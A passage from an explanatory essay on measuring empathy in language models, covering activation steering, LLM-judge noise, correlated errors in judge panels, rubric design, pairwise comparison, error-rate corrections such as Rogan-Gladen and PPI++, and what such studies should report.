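Cadile measures a different construct, the willingness to abandon a task to help someone. In one scenario, the model is collecting coins in a game when it comes across someone being harassed. Claude and GPT-4 wrote 50 pairs of responses to such scenarios, one putting people first and the other the task. The direction was the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of response.

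The paper doesn't define "success", but we can guess its meaning from the percentages. Cadile steered Qwen at eight strengths, four positive and four negative, and every success rate in the table for Qwen is a multiple of one eighth. Phi-3 had ten strengths, and its rates are all multiples of one tenth. A success was therefore probably a strength at which some score moved the intended way. If so, a useless steering direction would succeed about half the time by chance, which makes 65.3% much less impressive.

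This would also change the meaning of the result for a scenario about suicide, where the success rate for both Qwen and Phi-3 was exactly 50% at every layer in the table. Cadile interprets this as resistance to steering in a situation where safety matters, but chance alone would also tend to produce a rate of 50%. Cadile compared the directions with random ones for detection but not for steering, so we can't tell from the paper which explanation is right.

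Dolphin's result is stronger, but steering the model *away* from empathy made it return empty replies or repeat the word "move". Cadile judged whether replies were coherent by counting keywords and looking for repetition, and reports no positive control for scoring the steered replies.

There is also some doubt about what the direction represents. When Cadile used it to score 12 texts, the more empathic ones scored higher, but every score was negative. Cadile suggests that the direction may capture an "absence of task focus" rather than empathy. If so, steering along it might make a model less interested in collecting coins without making it care more about the person being harassed.

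Cadile's and Jisun's findings are compatible, because a model could become more likely to stop and help without its replies conveying any more understanding. So we can't conclude from Cadile's success rates that Jisun's instruments missed an effect.

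## What to do when an instrument fails its tests

The verdict on Jisun's attempt to steer models towards understanding was "unmeasurable". Researchers can often repair an instrument after such a verdict, but the right repair depends on why it failed. Averaging more scores reduces noise but won't fix a badly worded question, and no correction to the scores can recover a difference that never affected them.

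### Averaging repeated scores

If a judge gives the same reply a 4 on one run and a 6 on the next, averaging several runs can help. This divides the variance of the noise by the number of runs but doesn't reduce consistent biases.

When comparing two chatbots, scoring more replies is often a better use of money than scoring the same replies repeatedly. Suppose the replies' true scores have an SD of 1 point and the judge's noise has an SD of 0.5. Scoring each reply four times and averaging the results lowers the variance of scores across replies from 1.25 to 1.06, which cuts the variance of the chatbot's average by 15%. Scoring four times as many replies once each costs about the same and cuts the variance of that average by 75%. Repeated scoring is more useful when the researcher has few replies or needs an accurate score for each one.

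Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, measured how much repeat scoring by the same model would help when judging emotional support. They had 49 models talk to simulated people in distress, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the conversations twice on nine ten-point scales, such as "advice restraint" (holding back unwanted advice). The standard deviation between Claude's two scores averaged 0.095 points. When five different models judged the same conversations, the standard deviation between their scores averaged 1.439 points, about 15 times as much.

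The gap is probably smaller than that, because most of Claude's repeated scores were identical, which pulls the 0.095 towards zero. When the team averaged within bands of the score range, the figure was about 0.50.

The 1.439 also seems to include a scale that some judges applied in reverse. Claude gave 222 conversations a score of at least 8 for self-contradiction, and GPT-5.4 gave 218 of those a score below 3. Huang and colleagues concluded that the prompt hadn't made clear whether a 10 meant many contradictions or none, and they dropped the scale from their main results. Averaging a 9 and a 2 would give 5.5, which fits neither interpretation of the scale.

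The judges disagreed most on conversations with middling average scores, where the SD reached 4.23. Five judges can differ that much on a ten-point scale only if some score near the top and others near the bottom, so the reversed scale is a likelier cause than Huang and colleagues' explanation, that the quality of those conversations is debatable.

### Panels of different judges

Using several judges shows whether a finding depends on the choice of judge. When Huang and colleagues told GPT-5 to listen instead of advising, its score for advice restraint rose by 3.46 points with Claude as the judge, 1.67 with GPT-5.4 and 1.50 with GLM-5. The instruction raised the score with all three judges, but the size of the increase varied between them, and reporting only the average would hide that variation.

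Combining the judges' verdicts improves accuracy only if they make different mistakes. The statistician Leslie Kish's formula gives the number of independent votes that a panel of *k* judges is worth:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation between judges' errors)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine LLMs from seven model families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

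Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Choosing one judge per family didn't help, and the most strongly correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies. The result was similar on RewardBench, where the panel was worth 2.0 independent votes. It was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge, although identifying that judge requires human labels.

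Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. This comparison favours people, because a mistake that most of them shared would have been counted as the correct answer.

Repeated votes from one judge add even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found error correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 between repeated votes from MiniMax models on a set of difficult answer pairs, and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models. At a correlation of 0.7, five votes give about as much information as 1.3 independent votes.

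The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This is an odd example of voting helping less than expected, because the model did worse than a coin toss and five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%. The better evidence is that predictions assuming independent errors typically missed the panels' real accuracy by 8 or 9 percentage points, while predictions that allowed for the correlation missed by less than 1. Panels of different models also did worse than independent errors would predict.

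None of these tasks involved empathy, where the correlations may differ. A researcher can estimate them from about 200 replies that people have labelled.

### Counting behaviours instead of asking a vague question

Each judge asked "How empathic is this reply?" has to decide what empathy means. With a more specific rubric, the judge might count the feelings the reply names and the details it takes from the student's post, and check whether it includes a question about the student's feelings.

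When Huang and colleagues rewrote a vague rubric as a list of things to count, the standard deviation between strong judges' scores fell by 85%, and the judges agreed exactly in 19 of 20 cases. A much weaker judge, Qwen2.5 7B, hardly improved, so the remedy in that case is to use a better judge. The test was small and seems to have used role-play conversations, so the gain could differ for emotional support.

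Judges can also agree on a count that isn't a good measure of empathy. One of the team's rules for emotional support scores how well a model repairs misunderstandings. The judge counts the moments when the user seems to feel unheard (*R*) and how many of these the model acknowledges (*A*). Before some small adjustments, the score is:

score = 7 + 3*A*/*R* − 2(*R* − *A*)/*R*, or 7 if *R* is 0

A model that makes the user feel unheard twice and acknowledges it both times gets a 10, while a model that never makes the user feel unheard gets a 7. That may be reasonable for measuring repair, but including this score in an overall score would reward a model for making mistakes that it then has to apologise for.

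Counts can also miss the reason for a behaviour. Huang and colleagues had Claude play several characters, one of which refused to help and referred everyone to a crisis line. It offered no advice of its own, so it would have scored full marks for advice restraint on a simple count. The judge gave it 2.0, about the same as a character that constantly pushed advice (2.4).

The team had expected a high score, but decided afterwards that the low one was a good sign, because the rubric had distinguished warm restraint from brushing someone off. The low score could equally be a halo effect, since the judge also gave this character 2.1 for safety, although it mentioned a crisis line in every reply.

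After rewriting a rubric, the researcher should repeat the controls and have people rate some of the replies without seeing the rubric. People might find a reply such as "You sound sad about your exam and your parents. How do you feel?" mechanical, even though it would do well on the counts above.

### Comparing replies side by side

When a scale is too coarse to register a change, as EPITOME's was for Ana's warmer reply, a judge can compare the two versions instead of rating each one separately.

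Suppose a researcher has a judge compare old and new replies to 200 posts, showing each pair in both orders and counting a pair as a tie if the verdict changes. If the new reply wins 90 times, the old one wins 50 times and 60 pairs are ties, a split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 1,000 studies. Using both orders is essential. In Yang and colleagues' tests, swapping the answers changed 32% of verdicts from the smallest Qwen3 model and 14.7% from MiniMax-M2.7, a much stronger judge.

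Win rates don't show how empathic either version is, since both could be cold. They also don't show the size of the improvement, since a version that is only slightly but consistently better could win every pair. Side-by-side judging can still miss small differences, as it may have done when Zhang and Fan's two teaching models tied. The researcher should test the paired format on a series of versions that differ by known steps before relying on it.

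### Correcting for known error rates

The Rogan-Gladen correction needs a judge's sensitivity and specificity, which a researcher can estimate if people have labelled some of the replies:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8 labels 44% of replies empathic. Corrected for these error rates, the share is (0.44 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.6, or 40%.

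The corrected figure is less certain than the raw one, because the human labels only estimate the error rates. Lee and colleagues, who recommend this correction for LLM judges, give a formula for its variance that amounts to:

variance = (variance from the sample of replies + variance from the error rates) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

As a judge gets closer to guessing, the denominator of this fraction approaches zero and the variance grows sharply. The table shows approximate 95% margins of error, in percentage points, when the true share is 40%, the judge scores 2,000 replies and people label 200.

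| Sensitivity and specificity | Rogan-Gladen | PPI++ (explained below) | Human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | ±4.2 | ±3.5 | ±6.8 |
| 0.80 | ±10.1 | ±5.6 | ±6.8 |
| 0.65 | ±23.6 | ±6.5 | ±6.8 |
| 0.55 | ±73.6 | ±6.8 | ±6.8 |
| 0.50 (guessing) | undefined | ±6.8 | ±6.8 |

If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8, the researcher would do better to ignore it and average the 200 human labels. When the two rates are equal, Lee and colleagues' formula requires both to be at least 0.85 before the correction can beat human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

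Too few labels can make the correction produce impossible values. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity on one dataset from only three labels, and three of the four corrected shares were negative. With three labels, a single mistake lowers the specificity estimate to 0.67, and the correction then turns any reported share below 33% negative.

*Prediction-powered inference* starts from the human labels and uses the judge to refine them:

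estimate = human average on labelled replies + *λ* × (judge's average on all replies − judge's average on labelled replies)

Suppose people call 38% of 200 randomly chosen replies empathic. The judge classifies 42% of those replies as empathic, and 44% of all 2,000 replies. The labelled replies therefore seem slightly less empathic than the rest, so with *λ* set to 1 the estimate rises by the full 2-point difference, to 40%. A later version, PPI++, uses the *λ* that minimizes the estimate's variance, which here is about 0.58 and gives an estimate of 39%.

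Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, explains why PPI++ works better with bad judges. As a judge approaches guessing, *λ* approaches zero and only the human average remains, which keeps the variance from exploding. Even a useful judge may save less work than expected. With a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8, its 2,000 verdicts are equivalent to about 90 extra human labels. Kohli also cites a proof that if a judge is no more capable than the model it is judging, no such method can cut the number of labels needed by more than half.

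Comparing two chatbots is riskier, because the judge may make different errors on each. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied one correction to 65,704 pairs of comments from peer reviewers, although the labelled sample included no pairs in which people had written both comments. The paper describes the assumption that the error rates carry over to such pairs as "plausible but untested".

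Fiedler shows how badly a correction can fail when it assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, was close to guessing on Gemma's answers (sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.09) but did better on Qwen's (0.38). Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates widened that to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was more accurate. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points, roughly three times the true gap.

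No correction helps when the scale is too coarse. More human labels on EPITOME's three levels wouldn't show that Ana's reply had become warmer, but asking people to compare the two versions might.

### Does validation need human ratings?

These corrections treat human labels as the truth. Huang and colleagues argue that ratings of emotional support are too unstable for that. They put the typical correlation between two raters at about 0.45 and cite evidence that raters favour longer answers and that few human evaluations in language research can be repeated.

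One proposal is to use three "certificates" that need no human ratings. Judges from different companies should agree with each other, findings should hold up when other judges are used, and how well older judges agree with the current one should depend on their capability rather than their training date.

The best argument for this approach is that a judge might be better than its raters, and agreement with unreliable raters could never show that. Controls can provide evidence without raters. In Huang and colleagues' test with the characters, a character instructed to do well on every scale came first on all seven scales used, and 13 of 16 more specific predictions were right. The test is less convincing because Claude both played the characters and judged them.

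The best argument for human ratings is that judges that share a bias could pass all three certificates. Huang and colleagues accept that agreement isn't enough and that the certificates don't establish whether their rubric measures what people mean by good support.

Their evidence for reliability is also weaker than it looks. They report an alpha of 0.91 between judges, and at least 0.84 on every scale. The five judges can hardly have agreed that closely, because GPT-5.4's scores for self-contradiction correlated negatively with Claude's. An appendix suggests that the figure comes from repeated runs of one judge.

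They also compare the projected reliability of the five judges' average score, about 0.84, with the 0.45 for people, but the figure for people describes two individuals. The same formula gives the average of five people a reliability of 5 × 0.45 / (1 + 4 × 0.45), or 0.80. It also counts any error the judges share as part of the true score.

In 65 real support conversations, the rubric's scores correlated at only 0.17 with how empathic the people seeking help found their supporters. This gives little reason to think that a higher score means someone felt more understood. It doesn't prove the rubric is bad, because the sample was small and most ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5, which tends to lower correlations.

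Disagreement between individual raters is a reason to average ratings from more people, or to ask an easier question such as which of two replies is warmer. Experts in Kumar and colleagues' study, for example, agreed well on whether a reply asks about someone's feelings. Disagreement isn't a good reason to stop using human raters. If even a large panel can't agree on a question, a study can still report that language-model judges score two chatbots differently, but it shouldn't call this a difference in empathy.

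### What a study should report

Missing details can make a result impossible to interpret. When Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points. But their program recorded any unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and didn't count how often this happened, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

Yang and colleagues and Fiedler both list what studies should report. Combined with the tests in earlier sections, their advice suggests this checklist for a study of empathy:

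- The definition of empathy, and whether the scores should match experts, ordinary readers or the people receiving the replies.
- The exact model, prompt, scale and settings, and what happened to unreadable answers.
- Results for each facet. GPT-5 scored 2.44 points below GPT-4.1 on advice restraint in Huang and colleagues' study, but its average over all nine scales was only 0.32 lower.
- Results of positive and negative controls on similar replies, including the smallest difference the instrument registered.
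- Each judge's results, and the correlation between judges' errors if the study combines their verdicts.
- For side-by-side comparisons, the number of ties and how often swapping the order changed the verdict.
- How many replies people labelled, how the researchers chose them and how well the labellers agreed.
- The judge's error rates on each chatbot, with confidence intervals.
- Raw and corrected results, with margins of error that include uncertainty in the error rates.
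- The smallest change that would matter, chosen in advance, and whether the study could have detected it.
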